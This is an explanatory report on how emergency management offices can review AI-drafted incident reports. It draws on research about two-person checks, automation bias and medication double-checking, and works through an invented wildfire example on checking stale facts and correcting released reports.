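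Two-person review borrows an idea from engineering, where a system with a spare part keeps working when one part fails. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the hospital version, in which two nurses check a medicine before giving it, to the United States in the 1960s. In public alerting, the argument for two-person review came from a mistake in Hawaii.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

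On January 13, 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency ran a drill for a ballistic missile attack. At 8:07 a.m. an employee sent a real alert to phones and broadcasters across the state, telling people to seek shelter and adding "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alert was false, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. Staff had realized the mistake quickly, but the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that they took 38 minutes to issue a correction through the alerting system.

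The agency regularly ran this drill without telling its warning officers beforehand, to imitate a real emergency. According to FCC staff, the midnight shift had completed one drill without trouble when its supervisor decided to run another. Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018) reported that the employee who sent the alert thought the threat was real, while other workers understood that it was an exercise. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* reported that no second officer had to confirm the alert before it went out.

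Hawaii then required two credentialed warning officers to sign in and validate every alert and test (NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*). The FCC also told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would advise other agencies to have more than one credentialed person validate any high-impact alert affecting a large share of the population. In its final report that April, the FCC made about a dozen recommendations for preventing a repeat anywhere in the country (NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*), but they didn't require an agency with one person on duty to add a second.

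The rule suits the mistake in Hawaii well because a second officer would only have had to confirm whether the attack was real, and colleagues already knew that it wasn't. For a situation report with 20 facts, the second reviewer has to check each one, and perhaps nobody in the building knows whether Route 9 has reopened. A second signature shows that somebody agreed to release the report, but not which facts that person checked.

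### How many errors get past two people?

Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of the errors in a draft, which is better than the doctors managed with AI-drafted messages. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the errors, so out of every 100 errors, the second reviewer catches 24 that the first one missed. But if the second reviewer misses 80% of what the first one missed, 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% get through, and the second review catches only 8 more.

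The last column of this table assumes that a draft contains two errors and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the other.

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Errors that get past both | Chance that at least one of two errors survives |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (independent) | 16% | 29% |
| 60% | 24% | 42% |
| 80% | 32% | 54% |
| 100% | 40% | 64% |

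Two people can miss the same errors without ever speaking to each other, simply because some errors are harder to see. Suppose half of the errors are easy, and each reviewer misses 10% of those, while the other half are hard, and each misses 70%. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall. But both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, an average of 25% instead of 16%. In general, when the reviewers don't influence each other and find the same errors hard:

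share that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across errors

Here the variance is 0.3², or 0.09, and 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Stale facts make the variance large. Every reviewer who checks the line "Route 9 is closed" only against the road department's old post has a close to 100% chance of missing the error.

The first reviewer may also read less carefully because somebody else will read the draft later. If that raises the first reviewer's miss rate from 40% to 50%, and the second reviewer misses 80% of the remaining errors, then 40% of all errors get through, the same share that one careful reviewer would miss in half the staff time.

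### Why both people miss the same line

The draft can mislead both reviewers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's two best answers to 122 difficult items. This raised their accuracy considerably when the model was right. When it was wrong, seeing the answers made no meaningful difference to accuracy, and people adopted a wrong one more often than not. Two reviewers who start from the same faulty draft may therefore make the same mistake, even if they work independently.

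Seeing the first reviewer's approval can also influence the second reviewer. In hospitals, a check is "primed" if one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by reading out the name of the drug. The second nurse may then look for confirmation instead of an error. A draft marked "checked, OK to release" could prime a supervisor in the same way.

Rank and routine also affect whether a second reviewer catches an error. *Double checking medicines*, an interview study in a hospital, found four recurring problems: deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse explained why repeating a full check on an unchanged dose seemed pointless: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The nurse may well have been right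 about the dose, but a reviewer who reasons the same way about a road closure that has appeared in three reports can miss that the road has since reopened.

### Two people monitoring automation

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who ran the early flight experiments on automation bias, also tested whether a second person protects against it. An earlier experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows how strong the bias was in people working alone. Eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the other instruments were always accurate.

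In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues then compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events the automation hadn't announced and to follow its wrong instructions. If two people each missed 41% of unannounced events, as the students did, and their misses were independent, a crew would miss only 17%. Training about automation bias made people follow fewer wrong instructions, but didn't help them notice unannounced events.

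*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found that people can check less when they have a partner, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than those working alone. Even with both partners' catches combined, these teams did no better than one person working alone.

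Loafing may not fully explain that result. Someone who finds 60% of failures alone and 25% fewer with a partner would find 45%, and two such people would together find 70% if their misses were independent. The partners were probably also missing many of the same failures, unless people working alone were already finding almost 90%.

When participants expected individual feedback, they each found about as many failures as people working alone, and two people then did better than one. An operations center could copy this by recording which reviewer caught each error, not just that two people signed.

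Evidence from other industries is limited and mostly unfavorable to a second check. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found only nine quantitative studies outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None found that two people detected errors better than one. Most were of only fair quality, so a real benefit could have gone unnoticed.

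In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people spent 32 minutes looking for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People also did better when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyze several. Working out whether an old notice still applies takes more analysis than matching a road number to a source.

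### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide the most detailed evidence because some require two nurses to check thousands of doses a week. Johanna Westbrook's team followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did some kind of double-check almost every time, but only 36 (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse had shared information with the other.

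These mandatory checks made no detectable difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. When the check was optional, they made 29 errors per 100 doses with it and 37 without, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the circumstances. Nurses may have asked for help when they felt unsure, so perhaps both nurses paid more attention. But the study didn't assign checks at random, so something else about those doses could explain the difference.

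The same team later ran a randomized simulation with 82 nurses and planted errors, in which pairs did check independently.

| Nurses | Errors caught by a single check | Errors caught by an independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

If two nurses had each missed 33.7% of the errors independently, they would have caught 89% together. They caught 78%, so adding a second nurse helped about half as much as expected. Even when two nurses check independently, then, they may tend to miss the same errors. The drop among newer nurses could be due to chance, but they also performed worse as the first of two checkers than when checking alone, which suggests that they relied on the second checker. The double-check took about five extra minutes per set of medicines.

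Westbrook concludes that hospitals should end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when they need a colleague. She points to an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors and deaths did not increase. Her argument is strong against the primed checks that hospitals actually do, but in her own trial, independent checks caught more errors overall. Nurses told her team that such checks weren't feasible on a busy ward.

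The type of error also matters. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted two errors. One was a wrong vial, which a nurse could notice by comparing the label with the order. The other was an order with the wrong dose for the patient's weight. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* reports the results.

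| Planted error | Caught by a single check | Caught by a double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |

Both improvements are larger than they would be if the two nurses missed errors independently, which would give detection rates of 79% and 17%. Two nurses who can talk may prompt each other to look again, though with so few pairs, some of the difference could also be due to chance. The wrong vial resembles a hallucinated road closure, while the wrong dose, which two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed, is more like an outdated one.

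### Pairs and AI output

Few experiments seem to have tested pairs or teams reviewing AI output, and none of those described here gave two people the same AI-written report to correct. The closest is *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), which studied people diagnosing cancer with and without a predictive AI system. The researchers simulated committees by combining diagnoses that people had made separately, so nobody saw a colleague's diagnosis.

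Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and committees 70.5%. Committees would have reached 75.6% if their members' errors had been independent, so combining the verdicts produced only about a third of the possible improvement, even though the members couldn't influence one another.

People's errors were less alike when they had the AI during the task. A score for shared errors fell from 47 to 26, and combining their diagnoses then improved accuracy more. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that people adopt an AI's wrong answers. A mostly accurate AI can correct mistakes that many people would have made without it, but still lead them to the same wrong answer when it fails. Reviewers of an incident draft mainly face the cases where the AI failed, because the errors left in the draft are the model's.

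### The case for a second signature

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review, found insufficient evidence that double-checking prevents more errors than a single check. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient safety organization, supports double-checking if hospitals reserve it for the most dangerous medicines. Its response, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, pointed out that all seven of the reviewed studies that tested for an effect had found fewer errors with double-checking. Some had poor methods or few participants, and many didn't distinguish independent checks from primed ones.

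ISMP counts two of the seven studies as good-quality with positive results. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one good-quality study in the same review found a significant association. Both favor fewer, better checks. ISMP opposes a mandatory double-check for every high-risk medicine because staff without enough time will turn it into a formality.

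Even a second reviewer who has seen the first verdict can catch a slip that is visible on the page, such as a missing zero in a death toll or last year's date on a report. Requiring a second signature also slows down a hasty release. Before Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, a colleague would only have needed to say that this was a drill. A quick second look is therefore worthwhile for any message that will reach the whole public and is hard to take back.

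The delay is harmful if the rule also covers corrections. Hawaii's false alert lasted 38 minutes, and it could have lasted longer if a second officer had needed to approve its cancellation. An agency might reasonably require two people to send an evacuation order but let one withdraw a message that is plainly false.

Defenders also argue that a signature makes somebody responsible. This is true if each person signs for something specific, such as "I called the shelter desk at 5:10 p.m." If two people sign the whole report, each can assume the other did the checking, as the experiments on social loafing would predict.

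### Which second checks are worth the time?

A second reviewer is most useful when they check facts with the source of record. Suppose a draft contains five errors, of which three conflict with the supplied documents and two are outdated facts that also appear in the documents. A reviewer using only the documents misses 40% of the conflicts on average and both outdated facts. After two independent reviews of this kind, an average of about 2.5 errors remain (3 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 2). If the second reviewer instead spends that time calling the agencies responsible for the oldest facts, and those include both outdated ones, an average of 1.2 errors remain (3 × 0.4).

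The Sunday Times did this kind of check when it asked the Dutch police about the report with the invented football match.

When time is short, two reviewers should usually check different facts. Suppose ten facts are equally likely to be stale, each reviewer has time for five calls, and a call reveals a stale fact 90% of the time. If both reviewers call about the same five facts, they will find 99% of the stale ones among those five but none of the others, or about 50% overall. If they divide the list, they will find 90%. It may still be worth having both reviewers check an evacuation boundary, because a mistake there could lead to deaths.

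If two reviewers have to check the same fact, the second shouldn't see the first's verdict until they have recorded their own. For example, software could show the second reviewer the question "Is Route 9 open at Mill Creek bridge?" without the draft's answer or the first reviewer's initials. Both reviewers could still be wrong if they open the same outdated page, so they should use different evidence where they can, such as a phone call and a traffic camera.

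The instructions also need to specify exactly what to check. ECRI describes a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines meant for the wrong patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors when the checklist didn't prompt them to verify the patient's identity, and 80% when it did. For an incident report, "Road department confirmed Route 9 status at ____" is a stronger prompt than "Second review complete" because the second reviewer can't honestly fill in the blank without contacting the department.

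## How should checking be organised during an incident?

Staff should spend most of their checking time on facts that change quickly and could get somebody killed if wrong, such as evacuation zones and reopened roads. One reviewer can approve most of the rest. Emergency services and alert companies disagree about whether a language model should write about these high-risk facts at all, and whether a person has to approve the text before anyone else sees it.

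### Keeping AI away from incident facts

Bittle reported in October 2026 that most emergency management agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI. A ban that staff obey prevents AI drafting from introducing false details, such as a road closure that never happened, into their reports.

Watch Duty, an American nonprofit whose app tracks wildfires, promises that its alerts "aren't crowdsourced or AI generated". Its staff and volunteers, who include active and retired dispatchers, first responders and reporters, work from official sources, radio traffic and confirmed reports from the scene. According to KPBS (2025), when a fire started in Carlsbad, California, two of them confirmed that it was real and threatened nearby residents before one sent an alert to more than half a million phones.

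Some practitioners also worry that using AI may weaken people's own judgement. Riecker (2025), in *Generative AI in EM*, cites research linking overuse of AI to weaker critical thinking, and argues that after-action reports already show serious gaps in emergency managers' knowledge. Someone who stops compiling the road list by hand, for example, may get worse at noticing when it is wrong.

Doing everything by hand takes far more people than a county office with one employee has. Watch Duty has more than 450 staff and volunteers, according to its *Five years later, we're still hoping you never need us*. Its radio operators still had to sleep in shifts during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, as its chief executive recalled in Mills (2026), *2025 Annual Report*.

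Watch Duty uses software to flag possible fires, but people establish the facts. An automated system listens for emergency dispatches and alerts the team, then reporters monitor the incident and decide whether to notify the public. The nonprofit also has a project with Google to pick out important radio traffic using Gemini, with people still assessing and verifying the information.

A ban is also hard to enforce, and most experts think AI use is already widespread. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *An introduction to human in the loop* (2026) reports that 75% of humanitarian workers regularly use AI tools for work, but fewer than a quarter of humanitarian organizations have a formal policy. Handlogten searched for American policing rules on unapproved AI and found none above the level of the individual agency (*Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, 2026).

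A ban also does not prevent outdated facts. An employee who copies the Route 9 closure from the 3 p.m. report by hand makes the same mistake as a model that copies it.

### Letting AI draft and a person approve

Much official guidance accepts AI as long as people remain responsible. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025) describes AI as a decision-support tool that can help with staff shortages and heavy workloads, and says that introducing these tools requires significant evaluation. A National Guard Bureau memo lets public affairs staff use AI but leaves them responsible for the accuracy of what they release, according to NGAUS, the National Guard's association. In England, Humberside Fire and Rescue Service's *Freedom of Information* response says that trained staff make all decisions,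 with human oversight at all times.

The argument for this approach is that a model can condense many messages quickly, while a person supplies judgment and takes responsibility. Kates and Martuscello propose this division of labor between emergency managers and AI agents in *Keeping humans in the loop*. Barr and colleagues partly followed it in their report on AI in emergency management, using a generative AI platform for some portions and then reviewing, editing and approving the text.

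The main objection is that people may approve drafts without much checking. A July 2026 article in Humanitarian Alternatives warns that people can rely too heavily on AI summaries and accept hallucinations because they sound plausible. The experiments with planted errors in medical drafts support this. Someone who approves a road closure notice is answerable if it is wrong, but still needs a way to find out whether the road is open.

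A system can show reviewers more of its reasoning. In *From Data to Decisions*, Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026) describe an "AI Situation Room" that compares evidence from several sources, generates alternative interpretations and assigns confidence levels, with human analysts involved at critical stages. They report that pilots reduced mental overload and made judgments easier to trace. Their summary gives no error rate, so we can't tell from it whether the analysts caught more wrong facts.

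### Publishing first and correcting later

Some alert apps publish automatically. CrimeRadar, which summarizes emergency radio, puts this disclaimer above each summary: "Not official report. AI-generated from public dispatch audio. Verify with official sources." Nextdoor runs its alerts through a review system with human oversight "as needed", according to Firehouse.

The best argument for publishing automatically is that official information can arrive too late, which delays any app that waits for it. In the January 2025 fires, official alert systems lagged or failed, according to Watch Duty's *Tested by fire, trusted by millions* (2025). Rolling Stone's *Inside the Unregulated Patchwork* reports that after the 2018 Camp Fire in California, federal researchers reconstructed when each alert went out and found that bureaucracy and the chain of command had slowed some of them.

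A disclaimer is weak protection. CrimeRadar's appears when a user opens an alert, so someone who reads only the notification or a screenshot may never see it. Readers may also trust AI-generated messages too much. A research team found that people often thought these messages were more credible than human-written ones, according to Texas Connect (2025), a University of Texas publication.

The disclaimer also leaves residents to do the checking, and they may tie up the dispatch center's lines by calling. Futurism reported that Sheila Miller, a police spokesperson in Bend, Oregon, complained to a local news outlet that "there's no accountability" after an app misreported a "Shop with a Cop" charity event as the shooting of an officer.

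Watch Duty and CrimeRadar both start with emergency radio. Watch Duty shows that a service can be fast without publishing automatically, but this requires somebody on duty who can judge what the radio traffic means.

### A wrong fact or a late one?

A check delays correct information as well as stopping errors. It is worth the delay if:

chance the fact is wrong × share of errors the check catches × harm of an error > chance the fact is right × harm per minute of delay × minutes the check takes

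Suppose a fact has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a five-minute phone call catches 90% of errors. The call has a 9% chance of catching an error and a 90% chance of delaying a correct fact by five minutes, which is an expected delay of 4.5 minutes. Dividing 4.5 by 0.09 gives 50, so the call is worthwhile if publishing the error would do more than 50 times as much harm as delaying the correct fact by one minute.

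The threshold is much lower for an older fact. A status that changes every 3 hours on average has a 39% chance of being stale after 90 minutes, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about nine minutes. An evacuation order that came directly from the sheriff a minute ago may have only a 1% chance of being wrong, which gives a threshold of 550 minutes.

Nobody can precisely measure the harm from a wrong message or a late one, but it is often easy to tell which would be worse. If "Dam Road has reopened" is wrong, it could send a family toward a fire, while holding it for 50 minutes means a detour, so a call to confirm it is clearly worth making. With "Leave Zone 4 now", people could die if the message is even five minutes late, while a mistaken order would give them an anxious afternoon and perhaps make them trust the next alert less. Agencies should therefore spend less time checking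 warnings than checking announcements that a place is safe.

An incident report can often go out before every fact is confirmed. It can give the last known status and the time it dates from while somebody calls to confirm the current status. ACAPS, a nonprofit that analyzes humanitarian crises, considers timely analysis with caveats far better than none, and highlights the gaps in its information.

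Preparation also saves time. FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, advises officials to write as much of an alert as possible before an event, and warns that a rushed, badly worded one can complicate the incident. FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System* describes software the agency offers that turns facts entered by officials into draft alerts of 90 and 360 characters. The software takes its wording from an expert-reviewed database covering more than 50 hazards. The sender then goes through a checklist and gets any necessary approvals.

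### Sorting facts by harm and speed

This suggests a compromise between banning AI drafts and approving them whole. A model can write the connecting text, but ordinary software or a person should supply the facts most likely to hurt somebody if they are wrong.

| How to handle the fact | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Copy it only from the source of record | Evacuation zones; numbers of dead, injured and missing | Errors can be deadly or cruel, and one office has authority |
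| Confirm it by phone or radio | Reopened roads; beds in a nearly full shelter; anything past its expiry time | The official feed may be behind |
| Let one reviewer approve it | Shelter addresses; donation sites; opening hours | It changes slowly, or an error does little harm |
| Leave it out until somebody confirms it | Victims' names; the cause of a fire; damage seen only in a social media post | Few people need it immediately, and it is hard to take back |

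The same kind of fact can need more or less checking depending on the situation. If a shelter has 200 free beds, checking that number can wait until the next scheduled count, but a shelter with six needs a phone call before anyone sends a bus. A new road closure usually needs less checking than a reopening, unless the road is an evacuation route and the closure would send people another way.

Leaving out an unconfirmed fact is safe only if no earlier report included it. Otherwise it should stay in, marked "unconfirmed". Whoever receives an unconfirmed report of immediate danger, such as flames crossing an evacuation route, should radio the incident commander at once, without waiting for the draft.

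ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, also treats some AI tasks differently from others. It uses AI to tag documents by country, content type and source, and a person reviews the result. A wrong tag makes a report harder to find but doesn't change its contents. A separate pilot extracted figures, such as the number of people affected, from reports. Staffing and organisational changes ended it early, but it also raised harder questions about consistency and validation that ReliefWeb would need to settle before using the software, according to ReliefWeb's *Piloting AI for Humanitarian Information*.

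The office needs a list of the sources of record and their phone numbers before an emergency starts. Signpost's *Mapping Informational Sources*, a guide for humanitarian information services, recommends identifying which institutions make decisions, which carry them out and which provide aid. The list can also go out of date. After the attack on Pearl Street in Boulder on June 1, 2025, the Office of Disaster Management stopped providing updates on June 3, and the City of Boulder sent readers to the district attorney's page and the city's website instead. A tool that kept checking the old page could have treated the lack of updates there as a lack of news.

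### Grading the source and the information separately

Humanitarian analysts often have to use reports they can't confirm. SSHAP's *How sure are you?*, a technical brief for people assessing needs after a disaster, advises them to distinguish the quality of a source from the quality of its information. ACAPS considers a source's reputation, whether independent sources agree, and whether the information is plausible in context.

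The Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War, makes the same distinction with a letter and a number. The letter grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source nobody can judge. The number grades the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information nobody can judge.

Grading the source and the information separately is useful for stale facts, which often come from excellent sources. At 5 p.m. the road department's old post about Route 9 might deserve an A5. The A is for the department, which is reliable, and the 5 is for the post, which is now improbable because a deputy has just driven across the bridge. A single grade for "trustworthiness" would hide that difference. Four copies of the post wouldn't justify a 1 (confirmed), because they aren't independent.

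People find the two scales hard to keep apart. Earlier research found that graders mostly choose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, so they might give the old post a good number just because the road department sent it. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) had 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people rate information with various pairs of grades. When they rated the same information again, their answers were most consistent for grades that differed moderately. They were less consistent for widely differing pairs such as A5 and, contrary to an earlier study, for closely matching pairs.

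An incident office could simplify the code by attaching an instruction to each difficult pair. For example, lines that pair a reliable source with doubtful information would be marked "call the source". The code doesn't show how old the information is, so each line still needs its as-of time.

### Two hours of an invented wildfire

Suppose a grass fire starts above a small town at 2 p.m. At 3 p.m., a model drafts a report with four important facts. The supervisor opens the sheriff's evacuation map before reading the draft, then starts checking at 3:02.

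| Line in the 3 p.m. draft | As-of time | Check | Minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 4 is under an evacuation warning. | 2:30 | Sheriff's live map | 1 | Still a warning at 3:03 |
| Dam Road is closed. | 2:10 | Call to county public works | 4 | Still closed at 3:06 |
| The middle school has 120 free beds. | 2:40 | Call to the Red Cross shelter desk | 3 | 85 beds at 3:09 |
| Five people are missing. | 2:20 | Call to the sheriff's missing-persons desk | 6 | Two missing at 3:15 |

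The checks take 14 minutes and end at 3:16. If a colleague called about the road and the shelter while the supervisor checked the zone and the count, each would need seven minutes. All four lines matched their sources, so checking against the documents alone would have missed the two outdated numbers.

The supervisor corrects the draft. Meanwhile the wind turns, and at 3:18 the sheriff upgrades Zone 4 from a warning to an order. The sheriff's alert goes straight to residents' phones. When the incident commander approves the report at 3:21, it still lists Zone 4 as under a warning, although somebody checked that line only 18 minutes earlier.

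A last look at the map takes one minute and catches the change. The supervisor fixes the line, gets the commander's agreement by radio and releases the report at 3:24:

- Zone 4: evacuation order since 3:18 p.m. (sheriff)
- Dam Road: closed at 3:06 p.m. (public works)
- Middle school: 85 free beds at 3:09 p.m. (Red Cross)
- Missing: two people at 3:15 p.m. (sheriff)

If a zone's status changes every 3 hours on average, it has about a 10% chance of changing in the 18 minutes between the first look and the approval. The chance is about 1% in the two minutes between the last look and release. If wind makes the status change hourly, these chances rise to 26% and 3%.

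Repeating the other three checks would take 13 minutes, and the zone could easily change again in that time. The road and shelter checks can wait because a needless detour does limited harm and 85 beds are unlikely to fill within a few minutes. If only six beds were left, the supervisor should call the shelter again.

Publishing the draft automatically at 3 p.m. would have been 24 minutes faster. The zone and the road would have been right, but the bed count would have been out of date and the missing count more than twice the true figure. The supervisor could have saved much of that time by releasing each line as soon as somebody confirmed it, starting with the zone at 3:03. Recipients would then have received several short messages, and the zone line would have needed an urgent update at 3:18.

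If public works doesn't answer the phone, the supervisor can radio a crew near Dam Road. If that fails too, the report should say "closed at 2:10 p.m., unconfirmed since", and drivers should treat the road as closed. If nobody can confirm how many people are missing, the report should say "the sheriff has not confirmed a current figure" rather than repeat the earlier figure of five.

### Which steps have evidence?

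The evidence for this workflow is uneven, and most of it comes from outside emergency management.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Note a fact's status before reading the draft | Tested with timed puzzles; people followed fewer poor suggestions |
| Have a second reviewer check independently | Tested in hospital and rail simulations, with mixed but partly favorable results |
| Ask for a specific confirmation, not a general sign-off | Tested with nurses using checklists |
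| Grade the source and the information separately | Tested with analysts, who used the grades inconsistently |
| Sort facts by harm and speed of change | Judgment |
| Copy dangerous facts from the source of record | Judgment |
| Call the source of record | Judgment and established practice |
| Check again just before release | Judgment, supported by the formula for stale facts |

The untested steps may still be useful. A call to the shelter desk obtains information that careful reading can't provide, so it very likely helps. It is much less certain that a busy office would keep making these calls on the second night of a fire. The minutes given in the wildfire example are invented, so an office should time its own calls in an exercise.

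### Correcting a report after release

A report needs an update when a fact in it has changed since release, and a correction when the fact was wrong when released. The difference matters to anyone who acted on the report.

At 3:40 p.m. the sheriff's desk calls back about the wildfire. Two relatives had reported the same man under different spellings of his name, so only one person is missing. Before correcting the website, the supervisor immediately radios the search leader, who may be sending crews into danger to look for a second person who doesn't exist.

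The next step is to find every copy. A search for the record's identifier turns up the 3:24 report, a post on the county website and a text to the hospital. Someone also has to look for copies that software can't find, such as a number written on a whiteboard or read out over the radio. Records of where staff used AI can help if the same tool may have repeated the error elsewhere. In *Managing access to public generative AI tools*, general guidance for the Australian government, the Digital Transformation Agency asks agencies to document AI use and include human validation.

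The supervisor then marks the old versions "superseded at 3:48 p.m." and links them to the new one. The supervisor also sends a notice to everyone who received the report: "Correction, 3:48 p.m.: One person is missing, not two. Two callers had reported the same man. This replaces the count in our 3:24 p.m. report." Without the explanation, some readers would assume crews had found somebody.

The drafting tool's stored copy also needs correcting, or the 4:30 draft may repeat the old count. The notice gives both numbers, which helps people but could confuse a weaker model, as Guo and colleagues found with repeated old values. It is safer for the tool to take the count from the sheriff's current record.

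Alert apps often correct errors by deleting the post. Nextdoor and CrimeRadar told reporters that they remove inaccurate posts, according to Firehouse. Boulder police spokesperson Dionne Waugh objected that removal leaves it unclear whether anything happened. A resident who saw an active-shooter alert and can't find it an hour later might conclude that police had caught the gunman, that the alert was false, or that the app had stopped working.

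The City of Boulder handled a real incident better on June 4, 2025. At 2:45 p.m., it reported in its log that the road up to a research center was closed while police tried to contact somebody there. At 3:18 p.m., it added that police had the person in custody and the road was open. Both entries remain on the page, so anyone who saw the closure can find out how it ended.

Local agencies can flag or correct errors on Nextdoor's map, and their staff may know immediately that a report is false. However, somebody at the agency has to watch the map, perhaps during a wildfire, and every other app would need a similar arrangement. A small office might do better if each company gave it a phone number that somebody answers at night.

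Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told the same reporters that a correction won't reach everyone who saw the original. Screenshots will keep circulating, but the company could send the correction as a notification to every phone that received the false alert, instead of waiting for people to open the app and notice that a post is missing.
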